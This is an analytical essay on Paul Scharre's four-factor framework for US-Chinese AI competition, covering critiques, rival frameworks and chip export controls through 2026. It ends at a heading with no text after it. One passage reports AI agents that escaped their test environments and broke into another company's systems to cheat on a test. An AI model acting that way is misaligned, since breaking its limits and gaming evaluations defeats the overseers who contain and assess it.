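# Paul Scharre's "Four Battlegrounds": data, compute, talent and institutions as the sources of national AI power

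## The framework and where it came from, 2018–2023

*Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2023 book by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre about US-Chinese competition to lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Scharre argues that four "battlegrounds" will decide the outcome: data; compute, the hardware and processing power that AI models need; talent, the researchers and engineers who can build those models; and institutions, above all militaries, that put the other three to use.

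Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, with tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. There, according to the profile *Paul Scharre* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), he headed the group that drafted the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. He is now executive vice president of CNAS, a Washington think tank. His first book, *Army of None* (2018), dealt with autonomous weapons. His second, *Four Battlegrounds*, is about the wider question of what makes a country powerful once AI matters to its economy and armed forces. It has 35 short chapters, and Nash, in *Land Power Library*, a review series of the Australian Army, notes that four of the first five each cover one of the book's four factors, which are data, compute, talent and institutions.

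Scharre treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries at once as electricity did, and he expects it to change what national power consists of, as industrialisation did. *America Can Win the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) gives figures for that earlier change. In 1790 Europe, China and India had roughly equal shares of the world's manufacturing output. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2. Countries had come to need coal, steel and later oil to win wars, and Russia, which industrialised late, fell behind Britain and Germany. Scharre proposes data, compute, talent and institutions as the equivalent resources for AI. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a podcast interview from early 2023, he called it "a hypothesis" that AI would have effects on the scale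 of industrialisation.

CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which Scharre co-wrote, had already likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine and rejected the comparison with a nuclear device or a battleship. He also co-wrote CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019), which made recommendations for American policy. *Four Battlegrounds* keeps the distinction between a technology and a weapon, so Scharre denies that the contest is an arms race. He does write of a "race" to lead in AI, and Siddarth's *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (2023) treats the difference between a "race" and an "arms race" as mostly one of wording.

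### Earlier lists of inputs

Kai-Fu Lee reduced AI power to a short list before Scharre did. Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist there, named four "building blocks" in *AI Superpowers* (2018). The study guide SuperSummary quotes them as abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. Lee gave much the same list when he described China's structural advantages to Project Syndicate in 2020.

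Lee gave data the most weight of his four factors, which did not include compute. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018), written for Fortune, summarised his argument that AI had passed from an "Age of Discovery", in which brilliant researchers made the difference, to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers are enough and the quantity of data is decisive. China had more than 800 million internet users, who ran more of their daily lives through their phones than Americans did and seemed less concerned about privacy. Lee expected China to overtake the United States within a decade.

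In 2020, Ben Buchanan described an "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He summarized machine learning in one sentence, saying that systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data. His example was GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI released that year. For data, engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They then devised an algorithm to predict the next word in a sentence, with some 175 billion parameters, which are numbers that the system adjusts as it learns. For computing power, they ran the algorithm on high-performance computers for days.

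Buchanan thought compute was the part of the triad that mattered to governments, as a point of leverage between nations. In a Foreign Affairs article that year, he complained that policymakers treated compute as a boring commodity and talked a great deal about data and algorithms, both areas where he thought China did well.

Another list appeared in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020), which counted hardware, data and algorithms as the building blocks, and workforce, funding and immigration as the conditions that support them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal panel, included talent and hardware among its priorities, and its leaders' *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* called the shortage of people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. Most of what Scharre put together was therefore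 available before his book came out. The similarities don't show which sources he drew on, though, and Buchanan himself remarked that computer scientists had long divided machine learning into three parts.

Scharre's departure from the triad is clearest in the interview, where he starts from the same three technical inputs but drops algorithms. He says they "are really difficult to control", so a company or country has to look for its advantage in data or hardware. He does not defend this claim, but his earlier point about how fast AI technology spreads supports it. In early 2023, he said, China was in many cases only a few months behind breakthroughs such as ChatGPT. A method that rivals can quickly reproduce gives no lasting lead, whereas a chip factory is very hard to reproduce. He then adds talent and institutions, which the triad lacks, because people have to turn data and hardware into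 applications, and those people work inside organisations.

Algorithms still enter the framework indirectly, since the people who devise new ones are the talent that countries compete for. One possible reading is that the ability to produce algorithms is a source of power, even though any particular algorithm soon leaks.

### Data

Scharre disagrees outright with Lee's strongest claim, which was about data. He grants that China has more internet users than the United States or Europe, and that its government can collect what it likes about its citizens, but he thinks these are the wrong measures of an advantage in data. Companies gather data from their users wherever they live, so a company's worldwide reach matters more than the population of its home country. By his count, Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users in early 2023, while the Chinese app WeChat had 1.2 billion. Apart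 from TikTok, Chinese firms had struggled to win users abroad.

Chinese companies are not as free as the state to collect data. Scharre writes that the Communist Party had been quite active in regulating consumer privacy, partly because of a series of scandals and partly because it didn't want anyone else to have its surveillance powers. The United States had no comparable federal privacy law, and Americans had largely tolerated companies' data collection.

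The user counts do not fully answer Lee, whose case rested on the depth of the data as well as the number of users. Someone who pays, shops and travels by phone leaves a richer record than someone who only watches videos on it, and user counts don't measure that difference. Scharre's better argument is that data is not fungible. Data about one task rarely serves another, whereas any buyer can use a barrel of oil. About half of the world's billion surveillance cameras were in China in 2023, he said, but better data on Chinese faces does not carry over to other faces, let alone to an AI system for fighter aircraft. *The Geopolitics of Data*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly argues that traffic data from civilian self-driving cars would not help a self-driving tank cross ground full of shell holes. Before Scharre's book appeared, Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET,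 had denied in CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* that data is "a general-purpose resource".

A manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre a story that shows how narrowly a system can fit its training data. Engineers spent a week filming Marines walking and used the video to train a system to detect people. Then they parked a robot running the system at an intersection and told the Marines to start 300 metres away and touch it without being detected. All of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole distance, one shuffled along under a cardboard box, and another covered himself in branches from a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people from how they look when walking, so it failed to detect the Marines. Scharre tells the story to warn that AI can be brittle in battle, but it equally suggests that a large stock of data may be of limited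 value for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

Siddarth summarises the book's position on data as quality over quantity. CNAS's page for the book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), still calls data a vital resource like coal or oil, but adds that somebody must collect and refine it.

### Compute

For compute, whether others can cut off a country's supply matters more than how much it has. A choke point is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to everyone else. The chip industry has several choke points, at successive stages of its supply chain.

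Taiwan made 90 percent of the most advanced chips, by Scharre's 2023 figure, and he has likened the island to a Saudi Arabia of compute. According to Siddarth, TSMC dominates this contract manufacturing. Its factories need specialised machines, and companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together controlled 90 percent of the world market for them. Making the most advanced chips also requires extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints tiny circuits with light of very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells that equipment. The United States dominates the market for the software used to design chips.

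Scharre conceded that the United States did not make the most advanced chips itself. Its power came from further up the supply chain. Factories abroad relied on American technology, so Washington could restrict whom they supplied. In 2020 it used this power to cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from advanced 5G chips, which crippled Huawei's 5G business around the world, as Scharre (2023) recounts in *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China*. In October 2022 it used the same power against China as a whole through export controls. China was then importing more than $400 billion of chips a year, and its own factories made none of the leading-edge ones.

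Losing access to chips hurts a country because training a large model takes a great deal of hardware at once. Scharre said in the interview that models like ChatGPT used thousands of graphics processing units, the chips best suited to this work, for weeks at a time. His host, James Lindsay, objected that China could smuggle chips through front companies or eventually learn to make its own. Scharre replied that the restrictions on manufacturing equipment were almost more important than those on the chips. A country may be able to smuggle in some processors, but that doesn't give it the ability to make them.

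This leverage has two weaknesses, both evident from Scharre's own numbers. First, the hold over equipment lasts only while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agree, and in early 2023 Japan and the Netherlands had only just said they would join the American restrictions, with many details still unknown. Second, the supply that gives the United States and its partners so much leverage comes mostly from Taiwan, which the Chinese Communist Party has pledged to absorb, by force if necessary.

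### Talent

Scharre considers talent an American strength because people can move between countries. His figures are easy to misread because each percentage describes a different group. In the interview, he said that over half of China's top computer science undergraduates go to the United States for graduate school, and that 90 percent of those who do a computer science doctorate there stay in the country. In his April 2023 article, he gave the first figure as over half of China's best undergraduates studying AI, and the second as over 90 percent of the Chinese undergraduates who move to the United States for a PhD.

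Of every 100 of those top undergraduates, a little over 50 leave for American graduate schools. The 90 percent covers only doctoral students, and some of the 50 will be taking a master's degree, so we can't conclude that the United States keeps 45 of them. If 30 were working towards a doctorate, to pick a number for illustration, about 27 of those would stay. The other 20 might all stay or all go home, since neither percentage covers them, so the United States would end up with between 27 and 47 of the original 100. Even 27 would be a heavy loss for China, but quoting the two percentages together makes the loss look more exact than it is.

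Scharre also told Lindsay that most of the world's top AI researchers come from China. He was more reliable in print, where he wrote that more of the researchers publishing at leading AI conferences come from China than from any other country. That share could be well below half.

Scharre argued that the United States, with 330 million people, would be at a disadvantage against China's 1.4 billion if it depended on its own graduates, but would have the advantage if it could recruit from all 8 billion people in the world. He did not think China could match that recruitment, though it was trying to draw talent back. He cited an estimated 400,000 Chinese scientists abroad and over 200 state programmes for tapping their knowledge, the best known being the Thousand Talents Plan. He accepted that some of this amounted to espionage and wanted tighter screening, but he thought the United States gained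 far more than it lost from the movement of scientists, and that cutting it off would be one of the biggest mistakes it could make. Hoffman's (2023) review of the book in the US military's Joint Force Quarterly, *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, describes talent as the most precious of the three technical assets, ahead of data and compute.

### Institutions

Scharre defines institutions by their role in "transforming the raw elements of data, compute, and talent into practical applications", a phrase Siddarth quotes from the book. He mainly means armed forces, though the category is not sharply defined. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Four Battlegrounds*, he also credits American universities and technology companies with helping the country win talent, so an institution can supply one of the other factors as well as use them.

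His main evidence is the aeroplane. Americans invented it, but by the Second World War that gave the United States no meaningful advantage, because every great power had aircraft. Working out how to use them mattered more. The US and Japanese navies learned to use aircraft carriers in ways that changed war at sea. Britain had the same technology but fell behind, which Scharre blames on "bureaucratic and cultural squabbles" within its armed forces. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he repeated that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first.

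Historians of military innovation know the carrier case well, and Michael Horowitz had already applied their field's research to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). An article in Military Strategy Magazine supports Scharre's account of Britain: the three navies faced similar technical opportunities, but the Royal Navy, despite an early lead, failed to adapt its command structure and doctrine. Japan is a less clear example. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2023) argues that the Japanese navy also failed in the end, because it developed too few officers with aviation experience and its senior ranks still preferred the battleship. It adds that Japan produced seven carriers in 1942 and 1943 while the United States produced ninety, though that gap probably reflects shipyards and steel as much as doctrine. The British case is stronger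 for Scharre's purpose because it isolates the role of institutions.

Scharre thinks AI resembles the aeroplane in this respect more than it resembles stealth technology, which came out of secret American defence laboratories and stayed an American advantage for years. Commercial companies develop AI in both China and the United States, so both militaries have to bring it in from outside. In the United States, the obstacles include a procurement system that small firms find very hard to get through, and military culture. In a simulated dogfight that DARPA organised, a program from a small company called Heron Systems beat a human fighter pilot, partly with head-on gunshots that are nearly impossible for people and that the military bans in training as too dangerous. An air force run by pilots may be reluctant to act on that result. Scharre said that naval aviators had already been "very effective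 in strangling" the development of drones in the US Navy.

### How Scharre ranks the four

At the end of the interview, Scharre said that the United States could not compete on everything and should concentrate on hardware and talent, the two areas where it had a "huge asymmetric advantage" over China. The figures above show why he chose them. He claimed only that China's supposed lead in data was much weaker than people assumed.

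CNAS, by contrast, calls institutions "maybe the most critical" of the four, and Siddarth, summarising the book, calls them the most important. Institutions come first when the four are ranked by their effect on the outcome, because they determine whether a country gets any use from its lead in the rest. The ranking that puts hardware and talent first is based on the size of the American lead, which is what a government would want to protect.

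Institutions are also the hardest of the four to measure. In *Comment on Scharre*, Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, describes the framework as a "resource-based view" of military performance, after a business theory that explains a firm's success by its resources and capabilities. That fits data, chips and engineers well enough, since a country can have more or less of each, and Scharre measures them with user counts, market shares and percentages of graduates. For institutions he relies on naval history and the testimony of people who tried to sell software to the Pentagon. He still judged where the United States and China stood in early 2023. Both were setting up new offices to bring commercial AI into their forces, and he said the contest to use it well was "very much a level playing field".

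## Objections, rival frameworks and questions for research, 2023–2026

Siddarth, who reviewed the book for the Journal of Democracy in July 2023, agrees with Scharre that the United States is well placed to beat China on data, compute, talent and institutions. But she objects to treating AI as that kind of contest. In her view, Scharre "carefully sidesteps" the words "arms race" but keeps the reasoning. She argues that arms races bend innovation to the needs of competition and seldom produce better governance.

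### Is it an arms race?

Scharre had set out his answer two years earlier, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, in which an arms race occurs when two or more countries of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast in reaction to each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at over 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25. Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the definition as rivals but not in their spending. Bloomberg Government had found $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of a total of over $700 billion. A month later, he again denied that there was an AI arms race in a video interview, *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021).

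In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Scharre gave a figure of "about 1%", which probably comes from the same estimate, and again credited Bloomberg. He added that the F-35 fighter was a priority for the Pentagon but that AI was "not even a priority", whatever its leaders said.

The figure bears on Wallace's test even though it is a share of the budget rather than a growth rate. A 10 percent rise in a $700 billion budget is $70 billion, fourteen times what Bloomberg found for AI. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a year, the whole budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent. So in 2020 AI can't have been driving an arms race in Wallace's sense. I would trust the figure much less for 2026, since the budget is six years old and Chatham House (2026) reports that investment in military and dual-use AI is accelerating worldwide.

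CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, supports Scharre with a different argument, that profit drives AI and the leading companies are not building weapons. That argument has also weakened, because Chatham House finds that commercial AI firms are increasingly embedded in defence.

None of this really answers Siddarth, who objects to a way of thinking, not a budget. Scharre's 2021 article even concedes much of her point. He describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. He feared that this would push militaries to hand decisions to machines for speed and to field systems before testing them properly. Either can happen without defence budgets growing by 10 percent. His example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme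 ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

American officials have since adopted the language of a race. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. Lawfare quotes him as saying that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Scharre (2026) agreed that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster, but wrote that its procedures for checking whether a system is trustworthy would have to catch up. He has told TIME that his worry about AI accidents is a minority view among national security people. Scharre is right about the definition, but Siddarth has the stronger argument about the logic, because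 a government can act as if it were in a race whether or not its spending qualifies as one.

### What Siddarth finds missing

Scharre calls on democracies to "advance a positive agenda for AI governance", but Siddarth thinks the book does not supply one. It does not deal with the concentration of the most advanced models in a few companies, or with AI's effects on workers. She also finds no role for the public in it. Scharre writes that democratic processes give American and European decisions about AI a legitimacy that China's lack, but she sees few ways for citizens to weigh in on where AI enters their institutions. Among other things, she proposes an international body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to track the effects of AI on society.

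The defence that a book about national power can leave these matters to others is weak for labour. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that social safety nets would be essential to managing the transition, and that the United States had not built them to the extent needed when people lost their jobs to globalisation. If a country adopts AI quickly and abandons the workers it displaces, voters may block further adoption.

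A handful of companies hold much of America's compute and employ much of its AI talent, and the government cannot simply use either. Siddarth mentions the Google employees who refused to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to surveillance video. Anyone who counts these companies' resources as national power has to explain how the state can get access to them, which is partly why Scharre writes at such length about procurement.

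### The pace of AI progress

A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor (21 May 2023) found the book thoughtful, competent and extremely frustrating, and would call the four factors resources rather than battlegrounds. That word does suit institutions better, because a good procurement system in Washington takes nothing away from Beijing. But the two countries compete for the same researchers, and one of them can stop the other from buying chips, so "battlegrounds" is the better word for talent and compute.

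The reviewer estimates that about a quarter of the book lists ways China oppresses people, sees no connection between this and the future of war, and suspects Scharre of trying to talk the United States into one. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with his other work. He argued in April 2023 for working with China on AI, and he later proposed an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, like the one the American and Soviet navies made during the Cold War. The chapters on repression explain why it matters which country leads in AI. In Siddarth's summary, Scharre fears that Chinese leadership would spread surveillance and erode freedom abroad. But the chapters don't support his claim about what decides the contest, because China's government could be just as repressive if data and compute didn't matter.

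The reviewer also complains that Scharre never extrapolates from recent progress in AI to imagine systems doing jobs they can't yet do, and this objection has become stronger since 2023. Scharre writes that we needn't fear robots overthrowing their human masters, "or at least not anytime soon", and that the present dangers come from people who use AI maliciously or carelessly. Nash quotes the same passage with approval and finds it refreshing that Scharre doesn't try to predict future wars in detail, since few people have ever judged a technology correctly in its infancy. That is a fair reason to leave forecasts out, but Scharre makes one himself when he writes "not anytime soon".

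Three years later, Scharre's own think tank, CNAS, published *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan. It describes AI agents that escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems to cheat on a test, with no human directing them. Ben Hayum, also at CNAS, writes that four leading developers disclosed escapes during cybersecurity tests that summer. Agents that cheat on a test are not rising up against anyone, and one could blame the episode on careless developers, so Scharre's sentences are still correct if read strictly. But they are now poor advice on what to worry about, because Scanlon and Egan treat reliably aligning such systems with human intentions as an unsolved scientific problem, which more careful users would not solve.

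Scharre had already revised his expectations. In the 2025 interview he said that things he would once have guessed for 2040 were already happening. He called it "kind of bonkers" to deny that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could transform society within a few decades. He was puzzled that colleagues who rehearse nuclear wars in detail would dismiss the idea of an AI agent escaping from a laboratory as something out of a film.

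Scharre and the reviewer still differ over whether being ahead in research matters. The reviewer thinks America's lead in the most general systems matters more than putting 2022's technology to use, and that beyond five years advances in the basic technology will matter most. Scharre thinks the leading American laboratories are perhaps six to twelve months ahead of the leading Chinese ones, but says this lead "means nothing" if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier in adoption. His argument is convincing for ships and aircraft but weaker for cyber operations, where he expects the effects of AI to arrive much faster and a few months' lead could therefore be worth having.

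### Gross's objection and his research questions

Gross draws his objection from the business theory to which he compares the framework. Michael Porter and others argued that a firm gains too little from controlling good resources unless it also makes them work together. Armed forces face the same problem on a far larger scale. AI-driven weapons would probably need tens of thousands of sensors sending data in real time, and computers that can make decisions in microseconds and survive on a battlefield. The F-35 already runs on about 8 million lines of code, while the Apollo guidance computer used fewer than 150,000. Two American attempts to build a modern "system of systems", the Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater, failed because they were too complex.

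Scharre can reply that he defines institutions by their role in combining the other three inputs. The reply is sound, but it makes institutions a different kind of input from data, compute and talent. Better engineers can at least partly offset a shortage of chips, but it is hard to see what would offset an organisation's inability to put chips and engineers to work. Scharre and Gross largely agree on the causes of delay, though Gross adds that the United States has had less reason to upend its own forces because it has been the dominant power for three or four decades.

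Gross suspects that a real transformation of warfare may have to wait for a crisis. The United States overtook Germany in military technology during the Second World War, but only because it already had the science, talent and factories to mobilise. He therefore endorses Scharre's priorities and wants the United States to build up all four factors before the next great conflict. In the meantime, he expects AI to be most valuable in dull work such as maintenance, recruiting and supply. During the Gulf War, the US military used an AI tool to plan the movement of supplies and people. By one account, the tool saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous 30 years.

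Gross wrote his comment for an autumn 2024 National Bureau of Economic Research conference on the economics of AI. He used the framework to sort the questions he wanted economists to study.

| Factor | Questions for research |
|---|---|
| Data | Does each additional amount of data add more to AI innovation than the last, or less? When is data useful for both civilian and military purposes? Where data is bound to be scarce, as in some combat and mobilisation tasks, how far can models that people specify by hand supplement or replace machine learning? |
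| Compute | How well do policies work that promote advanced chip research, bring the supply chain home and limit foreign access? How far do export controls spur rivals to do catch-up research of their own? |
| Talent | How do education and immigration policy affect a country's ability to gain and keep AI talent? What attracts the best people to defence work? |
| Institutions | Which policies foster an AI industry that serves defence, and what keeps companies out of it? Which organisational obstacles slow military adoption, and how do particular AI systems affect performance? |

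Above all of these he puts a question of timing, which is whether an AI revolution in warfare is imminent at all.

This is the clearest documented case of the framework setting a research agenda. Some of the questions reopen points on which Scharre had taken a side. His view that data for one task rarely serves another is one possible answer on dual use, but Gross wants evidence. Other evidence that the book has shaped research is weaker. Bunker (2023), reviewing it for the US Army War College Press, recommended it as after-hours reading for military and policy professionals. CNAS's own technology programme is organised around AI, biotechnology and quantum science, not Scharre's four battlegrounds, according to the description in Remler's *Red Lines* (2026).

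### Rival frameworks

Before the book came out, CSET (2021) warned strategists against imagining a broad race won by whoever uses the most AI soonest, partly because that picture leaves out the vulnerabilities and costs that AI brings.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a fuller alternative in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), though he did not write it as a reply to Scharre. Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, a process that takes decades. He disputes the older idea that a country rises by dominating the new industries of its day. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, yet in Ding's account the United States pulled ahead because machine tools and the methods that went with them spread through so many of its industries.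 A large supply of ordinary engineers who can apply the technology makes this spread possible.

Scharre agrees with a good deal of this. He wrote in his 2021 article that the larger long-term gains from AI may come from civilian uses, because productivity improvements compound. He and Ding disagree about talent and institutions. Scharre counts top researchers and focuses mainly on militaries, while Ding emphasizes the schools and firms that train and employ everyone else. If Ding is right, a country could attract fewer top researchers than its rivals and still benefit more from AI.

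Daniel Remler, a CNAS colleague of Scharre's, doubts that relative position is the right measure. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself endangers the United States even if an American system is better, and that watching the gap makes governments complacent when it widens and defeatist when it narrows. He sorts the risks into three domains: physical force, the shaping of beliefs, and control of industries and markets. In each, the Chinese state can use AI directly, or Chinese models can spread abroad and create dependence. Scharre's factors are poorly suited to capturing this spread. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, so a criminal group with no chip factory or researchers of its own can use one in an attack.

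Remler still makes some comparisons. Independent tests of Chinese systems are scarce, so he uses American systems as reference points, and one of his charts is titled "A Widening Cyber Gap". He also still considers the inputs. He treats the ability of Chinese models partly as evidence of how far chip restrictions are holding China back, and how far distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is making up for them. Scharre commented on drafts of the report, and the two approaches are fairly easy to combine. Scharre's factors help to explain how a country comes to have capable AI, and Remler asks what harm it can then do.

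CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, supposes that AGI exists or soon will, a possibility that Scharre's 2023 book left for later, and asks how it would shift power between the United States and China. Stokes proposes five mechanisms: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI, and political effects that follow from the other four. Loss of control has no real counterpart in Scharre's framework, which lists things a country wants more of. In Stokes's account, building the world's most powerful AI could leave a country worse off.

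Even so, Stokes returns to Scharre's argument about the aeroplane. He writes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. He advises Washington to track both the inputs to AGI and the thresholds that advanced systems cross, which would mean keeping Scharre's kind of measurement alongside Remler's.

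## Chips: from the 2022 export controls to the H200 decision

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. *Four Battlegrounds* came out the following year, so it did not cause the policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, links them to supporters of "compute governance", who feared what China might do if it reached AGI first and wanted to slow it down by limiting its access to the hardware that AI runs on.

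### Scharre's position in 2023

In April 2023 Scharre expected the controls to hold back Chinese firms' most advanced models, but he thought Washington was in danger of going too far. Foreign chipmakers would have a reason to remove American technology from their products so that they could sell to China. Chinese data centres would turn to domestic suppliers because they were more reliable, and their orders would help those suppliers grow. The controls would also cover more and more ordinary commercial chips as chips improved, because the government had fixed the performance threshold.

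Scharre proposed that the United States keep selling chips to Chinese commercial companies, but not for military use or human rights abuses, so that Washington could still threaten to cut those companies off later. Washington could cripple Huawei's 5G business in 2020 because Huawei still depended on chips made with American technology. A company that has found other suppliers has little to lose from a cut-off. A general ban cuts off every company at once, which leaves Washington with no sales to threaten later.

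His harder line on chipmaking equipment fits with this plan, since China stays dependent only if it can buy chips and cannot make them.

The plan had a practical weakness, because chips sold to one kind of customer can be used by another. A cloud company can rent its processors to anyone, including a military contractor. The US restrictions on Huawei had also given every large Chinese firm a reason to look for domestic suppliers, whether or not a wider ban followed.

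### Smuggling and the research at CNAS

Much of what CNAS has since published on chips is about how to make the controls work. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) came out of a project on catastrophic AI risks that also studies compute governance. Its authors thank Scharre for feedback, which shows that he took an interest in the work but not that they used his framework. The next month, CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States enforce the controls more strictly, work more closely with allies, and build more computing capacity abroad so that undecided countries would choose it as their AI partner.

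Three of CNAS's 2026 publications address questions that Scharre had raised. Janet Egan and James Sanders argue that selling advanced chips to China threatens a key American advantage. Egan and Michelle Nie argue that chip controls limit what China can acquire today, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit what it can produce for years. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum analyse how Chinese developers extract the abilities of American models, and how Washington could detect and deter this. Egan and Nie's reasoning is very close to what Scharre said about equipment in 2023. But the summaries of all three in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) don't mention the four battlegrounds, and anyone who studies the chip industry could reach the same conclusions independently.

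Smuggling turned out to be a bigger problem than Scharre's remarks in 2023 suggested. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China through 2025. The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip in 2022, and the unit lets analysts add up chips of different power. The median estimate, 660,000, was about a third of all the compute China had, which is a serious gap in the controls even though, as Scharre had pointed out, smuggled chips don't teach China to make its own. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

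### DeepSeek and distillation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. R1 showed that a company short of chips could still build a very good model, but not that the shortage didn't hold the company back. Feith counts DeepSeek's leaders among the Chinese executives who have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. Many people nonetheless took R1 as proof that the controls had failed.

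Distillation partly explains how Chinese companies have kept up. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large campaigns to distill their models in violation of their terms of service. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that an adversary can query the public models underlying military systems without breaking into the systems themselves.

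This weakens the original case for chip controls, which assumed that a country without enough chips could not train the best models. If the country can copy those models cheaply, the controls delay it by months. But running the copy still takes chips, and more of them as more people or machines use it.

### The H200 decision

The Trump administration reversed its policy on chips below the top grade more than once. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and which was useful mainly for running models at scale. It allowed them again in July. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which Feith describes as far beyond anything China can produce at scale, and the approval took effect in January 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The H200s had to pass through the United States on the way to China so that the government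 could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that the United States agreed to sell China better chips out of fear. After China restricted exports of rare earth minerals, Washington sought a truce in technology, which he thinks may sacrifice long-term advantage for short-term stability. Feith gives a similar example from 2025, when the Commerce Department wrote a rule extending its blacklist to any firm at least half owned by a listed company, then shelved it when Beijing threatened to retaliate. The choke points that Scharre described in 2023 all belonged to the United States and its partners, but China also had one in rare earths and used it successfully.

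Nvidia made a commercial case for selling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

### Scharre's position in 2026

Scharre publicly opposed the H200 sales in June 2026 in *Losing the War of the Future*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. He wrote that the United States and China had reached "essentially technological parity" in AI, with Chinese models only a few months behind and distillation cancelling most of the remaining American lead. He still called for the ban on advanced chips to be restored.

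His argument rests on the difference between having a good model and being able to run it widely. He compares a country's total compute to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. By 1940 every great power knew how to build a tank, but the number each could produce mattered a great deal. Likewise, if two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many times more copies is stronger. In 2023 Scharre had stressed the thousands of chips needed to train a model, but in 2026 he put more weight on the chips needed to use one, which distillation does not provide.

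His other reason was that American companies could not get all the chips they wanted, so he counted every chip sold to China as "a loss for Washington and a boon for Beijing". This reverses his view of 2023, when he saw sales as a way to keep Chinese buyers dependent. If factories catch up with demand, selling an H200 to China would no longer deprive an American buyer of one, and only the comparison with manufacturing capacity would still support a ban.

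The Foreign Affairs essay does not return to Scharre's old worry that a ban would push China to build its own chips. It comes closest to addressing it when he calls for Washington to work with Japan and the Netherlands on tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, but he concedes that it has continued to make progress with an older method, deep ultraviolet immersion lithography. Feith calls equipment possibly the most important export-control issue, and says that Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China large volumes of it, as do American firms that export from offshore.

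Scharre accepts that chip controls will do little about distillation. He wants Congress to protect AI companies from antitrust suits when they share information about it, and the government to sanction the Chinese firms responsible. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the frontier. Scharre hopes to extend a three-month lead to eighteen months, so that the armed forces have time to put new models to use.

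### How large is the gap?

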